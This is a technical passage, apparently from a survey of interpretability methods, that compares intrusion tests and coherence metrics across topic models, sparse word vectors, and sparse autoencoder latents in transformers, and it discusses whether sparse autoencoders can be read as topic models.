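Human judgments are an imperfect standard for a metric to match. In 2021, human ratings and intrusion tests favoured different models, so no metric could have matched both. Some of the metrics' supposed errors were also reasonable. NPMI gave high scores to the real-estate and obituary topics, which are real themes of the newspaper, but most judges failed to find the intruders in them.

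Coherence metrics also do better at comparing whole models, a use that Lau and colleagues suggested, as Bhatia and colleagues note. The 2021 results show that such comparisons can fail for neural models, but they don't contradict the high correlations with human judgments for older ones. Someone who uses LDA on news articles or Wikipedia has more reason to trust NPMI than someone who uses Top2Vec on philosophy journals.

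Metrics based on word counts are also easier to reproduce, because anyone with the same reference corpus and settings will get the same NPMI. A company can update or withdraw a language model at any time, so Denley and colleagues warn that their own results may not be repeatable.

The strongest argument for metrics is their low cost. The 2021 researchers spent $2,084.91 on human judgments for six fitted models, including a pilot study, or about $350 per model. At that price, having people judge 100 versions of one model would cost about $35,000, whereas computing NPMI would cost almost nothing. A sensible compromise is to discard the worst versions using a metric and have people compare the few that remain, ideally people who know the collection. Judging three remaining versions would cost about $1,000 at the same rate, although experts would probably charge more than online workers.

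## What did intrusion tests show about sparse word vectors?

Researchers used intrusion tests on word vectors to find out whether sparse dimensions are easier to interpret than dense ones. In every experiment described here, people found the intruder more often in the sparse dimensions. Accuracy on the intrusion test depends heavily on how the experiment was run, and one method scored 28% in one experiment and 77% in another. Sparse vectors did about as well as dense ones in text classification, but worse on tasks that depend on exact distances between words.

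### Three ways to make word vectors sparse

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE) in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (2012). NNSE starts from a table of word co-occurrence statistics. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the row for word $i$, $\mathbf{a}_i$ its new sparse vector, and $\mathbf{D}$ a dictionary with one direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ for each new dimension. NNSE looks for the vectors and the dictionary that minimise

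$$\sum_i \left(\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{a}_i\mathbf{D}\|^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{a}_i\|_1\right), \qquad a_{ij}\ge 0, \quad \|\mathbf{d}_j\|\le 1$$

The two terms are the reconstruction error and a penalty on the values in the sparse vector, as in the objective for sparse autoencoders. Without a limit on the directions' length, the method could halve every value and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

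Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, start from finished word vectors and give them more dimensions than before. Their objective is similar, but it has a penalty on the dictionary instead of a fixed limit:

$$\sum_i \left(\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{a}_i\mathbf{D}\|^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{a}_i\|_1\right)+\tau\|\mathbf{D}\|^2$$

The version that human judges saw allows negative values. It turns GloVe vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, of which 91% are zero. That leaves about 270 nonzero values per word, hardly fewer than the original 300, so "sparse" here doesn't mean that a word has few active dimensions.

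SPINE is itself a sparse autoencoder, but its inputs are word vectors instead of a transformer's activations. It calculates each value $a_{ih}$, for word $i$ and dimension $h$, by multiplying the word vector by learned weights, adding a constant, and setting results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Subramanian and colleagues train it to minimise

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_i\|\mathbf{x}_i-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h-\rho^*)^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{V}\sum_i\sum_h a_{ih}(1-a_{ih})$$

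Here $V$ is the number of words, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the rebuilt vector, and $\rho_h$ is the average value of dimension $h$ over the vocabulary. The second term penalises a dimension if this average exceeds a target $\rho^*$, which Subramanian and colleagues set to 0.15. A dimension could meet the target without being sparse if its value were 0.15 on every word. The third term prevents this because it is zero only when every value is 0 or 1. A dimension that is 1 on 15% of the words and 0 on the rest has the same average and no penalty. Adding the third term made the GloVe version 22% sparser and the word2vec version 67% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

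### Four top words and one intruder

For word vectors, researchers rank the whole vocabulary by its values on one dimension. The judge sees the top four words and an intruder, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. Faruqui et al. and Subramanian et al. chose intruders from the bottom half of this ranking that were also in the top tenth of at least one other dimension.

The items that Faruqui and colleagues print include "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", with "identity" as the intruder. The other four words form two pairs, "naval, marine" and "industrial, technological", so a judge might find the intruder without seeing a theme that covers all four. Mimno and colleagues found the same weakness with chained topics.

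Faruqui and colleagues tested four kinds of word vectors. For each kind, they took 25 dimensions from the original vectors and 25 from the sparse ones, giving 100 original and 100 sparse items in total, and showed every item to three judges. Average accuracy was 57% for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones. In the text they describe this as a rise in agreement between judges, but in the results table they list the figures as accuracies. Agreement rose from 70% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa from 0.40 to 0.45. These kappa values are about what one gets by scoring each answer only as right or wrong, which counts two judges who choose different wrong words as agreeing.

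Faruqui and colleagues chose the dimensions for this test in order of variance, starting with those whose values differed most between words, rather than at random. For the sparse GloVe vectors, the 25 dimensions tested were less than 1% of the total, so the result is weak evidence about a typical dimension.

Subramanian and colleagues ran a larger test comparing the original vectors, SPINE and the method of Faruqui and colleagues. Both sparse methods used 1,000 dimensions. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each of 300 randomly chosen dimensions per condition. The table also gives the average accuracy on six classification tasks, calculated from the result for each task, and the rank correlation with human ratings of word similarity.

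| Vectors | Intrusion accuracy | All three workers agreed | Average classification accuracy | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 23% | 22% | 79.0% | 0.67 |
| GloVe, Faruqui method | 28% | 21% | 81.1% | 0.67 |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68% | 47% | 82.1% | 0.65 |
| word2vec, original | 26% | 18% | 81.4% | 0.68 |
| word2vec, Faruqui method | 42% | 28% | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| word2vec, SPINE | 75% | 48% | 81.9% | 0.63 |

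Workers did little better than chance on the original vectors, but all three chose the same word for 22% of the GloVe dimensions, compared with the 4% expected from random guessing. They probably often agreed on a wrong word, as the judges of the political topic did with "taxis".

The accuracies in this table are based on majority votes, with a random choice if all three workers disagreed. A majority vote is usually more accurate than one person, so these scores are not directly comparable with the averages that Faruqui and colleagues reported. For example, if each worker finds the intruder 60% of the time and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four words, the vote is right 72% of the time.

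### Why did one method score between 28% and 77%?

A third experiment gave yet another result for the Faruqui method. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, compared it with a new method that uses existing words as the names of dimensions. (Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of sparse autoencoders, has a first author of the same name, Adly Templeton.) The three experiments found these accuracies:

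| Experiment | Original vectors | Dense | Faruqui method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | four kinds | 57% | 71% | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Templeton | FastText | 31% | 77% | 80% |

The number of dimensions may explain part of the difference. Faruqui and colleagues recommended 3,000 for GloVe, and Templeton used that number, whereas Subramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to match SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE's dimensions became more readable when there were 2,000 or more, and the same could be true of Faruqui and colleagues' method.

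The choice of settings also favoured SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE for readability, using the automatic coherence metric of Lau and colleagues. For the Faruqui method they used the recommended settings, which its developers had chosen by performance on a word similarity task. The SPINE result is still useful evidence about coherence metrics, because people confirmed that the dimensions were readable under settings chosen with the help of a metric.

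Templeton's items were probably easier. They contained only lowercase words from the 20,000 most frequent, so judges saw no names or rare terms. The intruder only had to rank in the bottom half of the tested dimension and did not need a high value on another one. In one printed item, the intruder "devote" appears with "beetle, insect, bee, ants", and judges could pick it out by grammar alone because it is the only verb.

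None of this clearly explains why dense vectors scored 57% in the first experiment and between 23% and 31% in the others. High-variance dimensions may be more readable, and Faruqui and colleagues don't describe their judges, who may have been more careful than online workers. In all the experiments, sparse dimensions were more readable than dense ones, but the results don't show which sparse method is best, because the difference between SPINE and the Faruqui method may come mostly from the settings.

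### Did readability cost performance?

Sparse vectors did not generally do worse than dense ones in classification. Faruqui and colleagues compared the two on seven tasks, six of them classification tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The average score over all tasks and kinds of vectors was 71.0 for dense vectors and 75.2 for sparse ones.

The extra length of the sparse vectors probably explains some of this gain. Average performance for GloVe vectors rose with the number of dimensions until the vectors were ten times their original length. An earlier method that made vectors sparse without making them longer scored 69.8, slightly worse than the dense vectors. A simple classifier can use the additional dimensions to separate groups of words that share a dimension in the original vectors, so the improvement need not come from sparsity or readability.

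Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE beat the original GloVe vectors on all six classification tasks, so readable dimensions did not prevent good classification. It beat the original word2vec vectors on only three. The Faruqui method had the best average on word2vec, at 83.3%, although workers found its dimensions much harder to read than SPINE's, so readability was not necessary for good classification either.

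On word similarity tests, however, which compare the angle between two word vectors with human ratings, SPINE lowered the correlation for both GloVe and word2vec. Performance on analogies fell much more in Templeton's experiment. In an analogy task, the program has to find the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man", and only "queen" counts as correct. The table compares this task with two classification tasks. The smaller and larger penalties are two settings of the new method.

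| Vectors | Nonzero values per word | Analogies | Film reviews | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, original | 300 | 88% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Faruqui method | 136 | 65% | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| Templeton, smaller penalty | 127 | 50% | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| Templeton, larger penalty | 20 | 20% | 86.5% | 84.0% |

Templeton also converted the sparse vectors back into dense ones and repeated the analogy task. With the smaller penalty, the rebuilt vectors scored 83%, close to the original 88%, so they still contained most of the necessary information. The drop to 50% therefore came mainly from comparing words in sparse form. With the larger penalty, the rebuilt vectors scored only 33%, so most of the loss came from reconstruction error.

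Making the vectors more readable therefore worsened their fit, as it had for some topic models. Every sparse version loses some detail from the original vector. Whether this matters depends on the task. A film review contains many words, so small errors in their vectors may partly cancel. But in an analogy, a small error can put a neighbouring word ahead of the right one.

SPINE also had a trade-off between coherence and task performance, because high coherence came with high reconstruction error, which led to poor results on tasks. Subramanian and colleagues therefore capped the error and looked for the most coherent settings below that limit. Using 2,000 or more dimensions improved coherence and readability but severely reduced task performance, while using 500 made the dimensions harder to read.

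They describe an extreme case with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. Each dimension would be easy to interpret, since it stands for a single word, but "cat" would be no closer to "dog" than to "theorem". Such a dimension would also fail an intrusion test, which relies on a dimension grouping several words. Only one word has a nonzero value on it, so the other three "top words" would be tied with the rest of the vocabulary at zero, and judges would see five unrelated words.

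### Does it help to name the dimension?

Templeton gave every dimension a name by choosing the directions in the dictionary instead of learning them. Most of the dictionary consists of the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, and each word serves as the name of its dimension. Eleven more directions represent grammatical properties such as being a noun or being in the past tense. The method looks for a sparse combination that rebuilds a word's original vector. Without its grammatical terms, the result for "carbon" begins

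$$\text{carbon} = 0.79\,\text{nitrogen}+0.30\,\text{fossil}+0.13\,\text{wood}+0.11\,\text{global}+\ldots$$

In the intrusion test, judges saw some items with the dimension's name as a hint, such as "ant" for the insect item above. Accuracy was 80% without hints and 84% with them ($p = 0.040$). This is only moderate evidence that the names help, because three people answered each question and their answers are unlikely to be fully independent.

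The hint also changes what the test measures, because judges can compare each word with it and pick the least related one as the intruder without recognizing what the top words have in common. Higher accuracy then suggests that the name describes the dimension, which an ordinary intrusion test can't show. But judges never saw the top word of a Faruqui dimension as a hint, and that might have helped just as much.

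A dimension's name can also hide part of what it does. Templeton trained a classifier on film reviews and looked at the dimensions with the largest weights. As expected, "dreadful" and "horrible" counted towards a negative review and "fabulous" towards a positive one. The dimension named "shall" had the 24th largest weight and counted towards a positive review, which made no sense until Templeton read its top words. These were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so the dimension appears to represent a formal, old-fashioned tone.

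### Can sparse dimensions separate the senses of a word?

The word "tie" can refer to clothing, a drawn match or fastening something, but it has only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that this vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that the senses would have if they were separate words:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{tie}}\approx\alpha_1\mathbf{v}_{\text{tie1}}+\alpha_2\mathbf{v}_{\text{tie2}}+\alpha_3\mathbf{v}_{\text{tie3}}+\cdots$$

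In their mathematical model of text, an ambiguous word's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses, and each weight is the share of the word's uses that have that sense. To test this, they created artificial ambiguous words by replacing both words in a pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, then trained a vector for it. For GloVe, the cosine between this vector and the predicted sum averaged 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when invented words made up about 90% of the vocabulary.

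The sum alone doesn't reveal the senses, because one vector can be split in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore require all words to share about 2,000 directions, with at most five for each word. These directions have to be reused, so the clothing sense of "tie" will probably share one with "shirt" and "jacket". The nearest words to the five directions for "tie" begin as follows:

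- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The first four directions are plausible, although two are about sport. The opera direction is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say the last one or two often are. They also excluded about 100 of the 2,000 directions as meaningless.

A "police lineup" test, inspired by the intrusion test, compared the method with people. College students had described 704 senses of 200 words, using eight related words for each sense. For "bat", one sense was "navigate, nocturnal, mouse, wing, cave, sonic, fly, dark" and another was about hitting a ball. In the test, a person or program sees a word and 20 of these descriptions, and has to choose the ones that describe senses of that word.

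When the program chose four descriptions, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would have been correct about 18% of the time, because a word has 3.5 senses on average. The program performed similarly to non-native English speakers.

Unlike an intrusion test, the lineup doesn't show whether people can interpret the 2,000 directions, because people supplied the descriptions of the senses and the program had to recognise them. It also doesn't test the directions alone, since the program used the whole word vector as well. Arora and colleagues explain that 2,000 directions are too few to represent all the senses of English words.

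### Can a formula replace the judges?

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using ℓ1 Regularized Online Learning*, replaced the human judge with a distance ratio. The program makes an intrusion item for each dimension and calculates

$$\text{DR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\text{Inter}_i}{\text{Intra}_i}$$

where $K$ is the number of dimensions, $\text{Inter}_i$ is the average distance from the intruder to the top words of dimension $i$, and $\text{Intra}_i$ is the average distance between the top words. A ratio well above 1 means that the intruder is far from a tight group.

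The problem is that the metric computes distances from the same vectors it is evaluating. Suppose four unrelated words each have a value of 1 on the tested dimension, 1 on another dimension of their own, and 0 elsewhere. Any two of them are √2, or about 1.41, apart. An intruder with a value of 1 on two different dimensions and 0 elsewhere is √4, or 2, from each top word. The ratio is therefore about 1.41, even though the top words are unrelated. They are closer to each other because the model put them on the same dimension, but the metric counts that closeness as evidence that they belong together.

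Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, made this objection to metrics that are calculated directly from the vectors. Their alternative uses word lists written by people. They took lists from an educational website and edited them into 110 categories such as "car", "cooking" and "geography", with an average of 91 words each. Their score for dimension $i$ and category $j$ is

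$$\text{IS}_{i,j}=\frac{|S_j\cap V_i(\lambda n_j)|}{n_j}\times 100$$

Here $S_j$ is the set of words in the category, $n_j$ is their number, and $V_i(\lambda n_j)$ contains the top $\lambda n_j$ words of the dimension. They recommend $\lambda=5$. For a category of 20 metals, $V_i$ then contains the top 100 words, and if 12 of the metals are among them, the score is 60. Because dense dimensions have two ends, the program repeats this with the bottom of the ranking and keeps the higher value. A dimension's final score is its highest score across all the categories.

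GloVe scored 12.0 on average, not far above the 5.1 for random vectors. This is consistent with the near-chance accuracy of the GloVe dimensions in the test by Subramanian and colleagues. Şenel and colleagues also built new vectors in which each dimension represents one of the 110 categories, and these scored 71.3. That score is little evidence of readability in general, because the same word lists were used to define the dimensions and to score them.

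The score only covers categories that are on the lists. Şenel and colleagues point out that people can group "sun", "lemon" and "honey" by colour, and that the number of such groupings is practically unlimited. Narrow dimensions can also score too low. If the top words of a dimension include ten citrus fruits and the nearest category is a list of 91 foods, those ten words contribute only 11 points, although a judge would see the theme immediately. Şenel and colleagues propose the score as a replacement for the intrusion test but didn't compare it with human judgments, so we don't know how often the two would disagree.

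### From words to tokens

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied sparse coding to a transformer's activations, in which the same word has a different vector in each context. They used BERT, a transformer with 12 layers, and learned a single dictionary for the vectors from all of them. As in NNSE, the coefficients can't be negative:

$$\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{\Phi}\boldsymbol{\alpha}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}, \qquad \alpha_c\ge 0$$

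Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of a token at one layer, the columns of $\mathbf{\Phi}$ are the directions, $\alpha_c$ is the strength of direction $c$, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the remaining error. Each direction plays the same role as a latent of a sparse autoencoder, but an optimisation procedure finds the strengths separately for every token, whereas an autoencoder would calculate them in one step.

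One direction represents "left" in the sense of leaving. In the input to the first layer, it was equally strong for every sense of the word, including "left hand" and "left wing". By layer 4, the examples where it was strongest were all about leaving. Yun and colleagues checked this on a corpus with hand-labelled parts of speech. A classifier that used only the strength of this direction classified "left" as a verb or not with an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

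Other directions respond to patterns instead of words. One represents measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". Yun and colleagues read its 200 strongest examples at several layers. None fitted this description at layer 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% did at layer 10. The same direction can therefore need different descriptions at different layers.

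They also wrote new text to test their descriptions. One direction seemed to represent several adjectives in a row. Its strength was 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs, 9.2 with other positive adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones, and 6.2 with neutral ones such as "smooth" and "electronic". This suggests that the direction also depends on how evaluative the adjectives are, so the description was incomplete. The top examples alone would not have shown this if they all came from enthusiastic reviews.

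Yun and colleagues chose which directions to describe in detail, so their examples don't show how many of the others are readable. A word intrusion test would not have shown this either. The top four words for the "left" direction at layer 4 are all "left", so any other word would be an obvious intruder. But the direction would get the same perfect score on the input to the first layer, where it mixes several senses.

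## Is a sparse autoencoder a topic model?

Girrbach and Akata argue that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a topic model. They change LDA so that it generates vectors instead of words, and show that under certain assumptions the most probable topic strengths minimise the SAE loss function. They also turned latents into topics, which were more coherent on average than those of eight neural topic models, as judged by a language model. The derivation shows that an SAE can be read as a kind of topic model, but the same loss function can also be derived without assuming any topics. The experiment used one vector per document and merged the latents into groups, so it is weak evidence about single latents on the tokens of a transformer.

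### Generating a vector instead of a text

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a whole text or image into one vector, its embedding, so that similar items get similar vectors. Girrbach and Akata's continuous topic model describes how such a vector could arise, in steps that match LDA's:

| | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Topic proportions | drawn from a Dirichlet distribution | the same |
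| Number of parts | number of words in the document | number of contributions to the embedding |
| Topic of each part | drawn according to the proportions | the same |
| Content of each part | a word from the topic's distribution | a direction close to the topic's own, times a random positive strength |
| Result | word counts | the sum of all contributions, plus random noise |

In both models, the expected result is a sum of the topics weighted by their proportions. But a topic in the continuous model is a direction with no list of words, so anyone who wants to interpret it has to find the words separately.

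### From the model to the loss function

The derivation for SAEs with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the activation strengths) needs three assumptions:

1. Each embedding is the sum of a huge number of tiny contributions, and their total stays finite.
2. All contributions from topic $k$ point in exactly the same direction, $\mathbf{d}_k$.
3. For given proportions, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

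Let $\theta_k$ be the proportion of topic $k$, $s$ the total strength of all topics, and $a_k=s\theta_k$ the strength of topic $k$. The embedding is then

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_k a_k\mathbf{d}_k+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Without the noise, this is how an SAE rebuilds a vector from its latents. To find the most probable strengths for an observed embedding, we multiply the probability of the embedding given the strengths by the prior probability of the strengths, and maximise the product. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a sum to minimise:

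$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_k a_k\mathbf{d}_k\Big\|^2+\beta s+(1-\kappa)\log s+\sum_k(1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise. The two terms with $s$ come from a gamma distribution for the total strength, with shape $\kappa$ and rate $\beta$, and the last term comes from the Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_k$. Girrbach and Akata set $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ to 1, which removes both logarithms. The proportions add up to one, so $s$ equals $\sum_k a_k$, and the remaining terms are the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss with $\lambda=2\sigma^2\beta$.

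For TopK autoencoders, the derivation replaces the first assumption with the assumption that a fixed number of topics are active. The exact calculation would require searching all combinations of active topics, so the encoder picks one directly.

One step in the L1 derivation is doubtful. A topic's actual share of the total strength varies randomly around $\theta_k$, and we can ignore this variation only if $\kappa$ is large. For a topic with a proportion of 0.5, the standard deviation of the share is 0.016 if $\kappa$ is 1,000, but 0.35 if $\kappa$ is 1, the value the derivation ends up using.

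Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 1 also makes all mixtures of topics equally probable. With 3,072 topics, the largest topic in a document would make up only about 0.3% of it on average. Documents drawn from this model would contain small amounts of almost every topic, the opposite of what people expect from a topic model. Values below 1 would concentrate each document on fewer topics, but they would also bring back a logarithm that the SAE loss doesn't have.

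The same loss follows more simply if each strength independently has an exponential distribution with density $\beta e^{-\beta a_k}$, because the negative logarithm of the joint density is then $\beta\sum_k a_k$ plus a constant. This derivation needs no documents, proportions or tiny contributions. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of reading to Olshausen and Field's 1990s neuroscience work on sparse coding. So an SAE is a topic model in much the same sense as any other sparse coding method, including NNSE.

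### Which assumptions fit transformer activations?

The assumption of many tiny contributions is hard to check because we can only observe their sum. Girrbach and Akata illustrate the assumption with simulated embeddings. When each embedding is the sum of 5 contributions, the embeddings form separate clumps, for which squared error is a poor fit. With 500 contributions, they form smooth clouds around the expected value.

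The assumption that each topic has a single direction is doubtful if activations lie on curved surfaces. An SAE may need several latents to cover such a surface, even if a person would describe all of it the same way. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the surface has at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, some neighbouring points must get different sets of latents. They suggest this could explain why SAEs often split one concept into several latents.

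Latents also tend to occur together. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), latents for offensive language often appeared in the same internet comments as latents for race, gender and religion. The third assumption doesn't strictly rule this out, because it applies only once the proportions are given. But the Dirichlet distribution makes the proportions nearly independent, as it does in LDA.

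A more serious mismatch is that LDA gives all the words of a document the same topic proportions, whereas an SAE trained on tokens does not link the tokens of a document. Its loss is a sum over separate tokens and would stay the same if we shuffled them. An SAE trained on document embeddings avoids this problem because each embedding represents a whole text. In the two language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew as the text went on, but the SAE loss treats every position alike.

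The latents can be useful despite these false assumptions. The penalty only favours certain solutions, so an SAE can still learn latents that activate together if this improves reconstruction. LDA also makes an unrealistic assumption, that word order doesn't matter, yet people can interpret many of its topics.

Some evidence from images suggests that a better assumption helps. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that a latent for a visual concept may miss parts of the object it should cover. They added a loss term that encourages neighbouring image patches to share latents, while a second set of strengths accounts for local details. On artificial data with known concepts, this recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings, although the data had the same kind of spatial structure that the method assumes. On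 a real vision model, the latents matched concepts better, but the SAE rebuilt fine details less accurately.

### Turning latents into topics

To compare latents with ordinary topics, Girrbach and Akata had to give them words and reduce their number. They did this separately for each of five collections (newsgroup messages, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets):

1. They trained an SAE with 3,072 latents on the embeddings of the documents.
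2. They kept the SAE fixed and learned a word distribution for each latent, so that the latents active on a document would predict its words. A separate background distribution accounted for generally frequent words, and rarer words had more weight.
3. They averaged the word vectors of each latent's most probable words, and used these averages to cluster the latents into 50 to 500 groups. The combined word distribution of each group became a topic.

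The judge was Phi-4, a Microsoft language model. Each intrusion question combined five of a topic's top 20 words with one word from another topic, so chance accuracy was 16.7%. Phi-4 also rated each topic's top 20 words from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the five collections; the best other model varies by cell.

| Topics | Intrusion accuracy, SAE topics | Best other model | Rating, SAE topics | Best other model |
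|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.3% | 44.6% | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| 100 | 51.5% | 38.5% | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| 200 | 46.6% | 37.6% | 75.7 | 68.2 |
| 300 | 43.5% | 33.4% | 74.2 | 65.7 |
| 500 | 40.5% | 31.8% | 71.2 | 59.6 |

These accuracies are well below the 65% to 80% of the 2009 experiment, but the two sets of results aren't comparable. Lower-ranked words usually fit a topic's theme less well, which makes the intruder harder to find.

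The averages exaggerate the lead of the SAE topics, because some of the other models failed completely on some collections. CombinedTM, which also uses document embeddings, scored at chance level on tweets. Without the tweets, its accuracy with 50 topics rises from 40.9% to 46.9%, compared with 54.0% for the SAE topics. CombinedTM was more accurate than the SAE topics in 7 of the 25 combinations of collection and number of topics, all on newsgroup messages or restaurant reviews. The comparison did not include LDA, which has often done well with human judges, and no people judged these topics.

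It is also unclear how much of the coherence comes from the latents. The clustering step groups latents whose words have similar word vectors, so it favours lists of related words whatever the latents represent. A useful control would put another set of directions through the same steps, but Girrbach and Akata don't report one.

Girrbach and Akata tested whether the topics fit the documents. They gave Phi-4 a document with one active topic and one inactive topic, and asked it whether each was relevant. It accepted only 38.3% of the active SAE topics, compared with 29.0% for the next-best model. It correctly rejected about 95% of the inactive ones. Girrbach and Akata suggest that active topics are often too broad for Phi-4 to recognise as relevant. They acknowledge that a latent's activation strength doesn't always reflect how important its topic is to the document.

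Each group combines about 60 latents on average with 50 topics, and about six with 500. The SAE topics became less coherent as the groups got smaller, but most of the other models also did worse with more topics, so we can't tell how readable individual latents would be. A token-level latent may also respond to things that a document embedding largely averages out, such as punctuation or the grammatical role of a word.

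### Using latents in place of words

Mechanistic topic models treat latents as words rather than topics. The method runs each document through a transformer, records which latents are active, and fits an existing topic model to them. Each topic is then a list of latents, which people interpret by reading the latents' descriptions. For example, one topic from US Congress bills combined latents described as being about immigration status, government policy and labour conditions.

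The developers started with about 16,000 latents from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They removed latents that were active too often and those described as being about programming, mathematics, grammar, formatting or very common words, which left about 8,750. Without this filter, the topics were poor. Many transformer latents are apparently not the kind of theme that topic models need.

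For the intrusion test, GPT-4.1 received the descriptions of five latents from a topic and one from outside it. The table compares ordinary LDA with LDA fitted to latents. Ratings are on the three-point scale.

| Collection | Intrusion, words | Intrusion, latents | Rating, words | Rating, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 75% | 83% | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Congress bills | 71% | 81% | 2.96 | 2.88 |
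| Wikipedia | 77% | 85% | 2.83 | 2.77 |
| Business reviews | 61% | 78% | 2.35 | 2.77 |
| News | 75% | 80% | 2.83 | 2.71 |
| Comments expressing emotion | 56% | 80% | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Poems | 55% | 73% | 2.30 | 2.61 |
| Creative writing | 79% | 80% | 2.63 | 2.78 |

Latents did better than words on intrusion in all eight collections, but words had higher ratings in four. Among all the topic models compared, a word-based model had the highest rating in each of the first five collections. Latents helped most on poems and short comments, where documents with the same mood may share few words.

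The two intrusion columns measure slightly different things. A description is a whole phrase and gives the judge more information than a single word, which may be one reason why latents did better on intrusion than on ratings. The judge also never sees the text on which a latent is active, so the test can't detect a wrong description that happens to suit the topic. Before the test, a language model removed up to two misfits from each topic's top items. It did this for the word-based models too, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but all the scores are probably higher than they would be for unedited topics.

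### Themes or mechanisms?

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are thematic components, good for discovering what a collection contains but less suitable for controlling a model one latent at a time. Others hope that latents are parts of the computation that produces the model's output.

Jiang and colleagues' results support the use of latents as themes. They run documents through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and take each latent's highest activation in the document, which labels every text with up to 65,536 properties. They then look for latents that are more common in one collection than in another. When they compared answers from different chatbots, this search suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models, and a language model that checked the answers found a difference of 20 percentage points. Such searches cost between a half and an eighth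 as much as having a language model propose the differences.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. They found the combinations through pairs of latents with a high NPMI but unrelated descriptions, whereas a language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time. These methods don't require a latent to affect the reader model's output, and the texts can come from a different model or from people. The latent does need to be active on the right texts and have an accurate description, and Jiang and colleagues relabelled some latents because the existing descriptions weren't good enough.

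The case for mechanisms starts from the fact that a transformer continues to compute with its activations, so researchers can change a latent and observe what happens to the output. This is impossible for an LDA topic. In work on mechanistic topic models, researchers tried this with whole topics. They added up the directions of a topic's latents, weighted by importance, and inserted the result into Gemma's activations. With a sports topic at high strength, the prompt "A text about" led to text about basketball. A language model was then asked to choose the text most relevant to the topic from a set in which half the texts came from the altered model. It chose one of those 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 50% by chance. At the highest strength, however, the text became much less natural, and its perplexity rose from about 6 to between 11 and 20.

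This shows that directions built from latents can influence what a model writes. It is weaker evidence that single latents are the right units, because using all of a topic's latents had a larger effect than using only the top one, five or ten. A theme may be spread over many latents, each with some influence.

Neither the derivation nor Girrbach and Akata's experiments can settle the dispute. The derivation describes how a vector could be composed of directions, which is possible whether or not any later layer uses them. Girrbach and Akata never changed a latent to see whether a model's output would change.

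## How is the test run on transformer latents, and what has it found?

Paulo and Belrose adapted the intrusion test to single latents by replacing the words with passages of text. People found the intruding passage 65% of the time, against 20% expected by chance, and the best language models scored the latents much as people did. But the results come from 56 latents of one small model, and the human judges were the authors. In a later experiment on a protein model, a simple rule that used only the highlighted items did as well as the language model judge.

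### From words to passages

Because a latent responds to tokens in context, a judge has to see whole passages. Paulo and Belrose also found that many latents are active on several tokens in a passage, sometimes next to each other. Each test item takes four steps:

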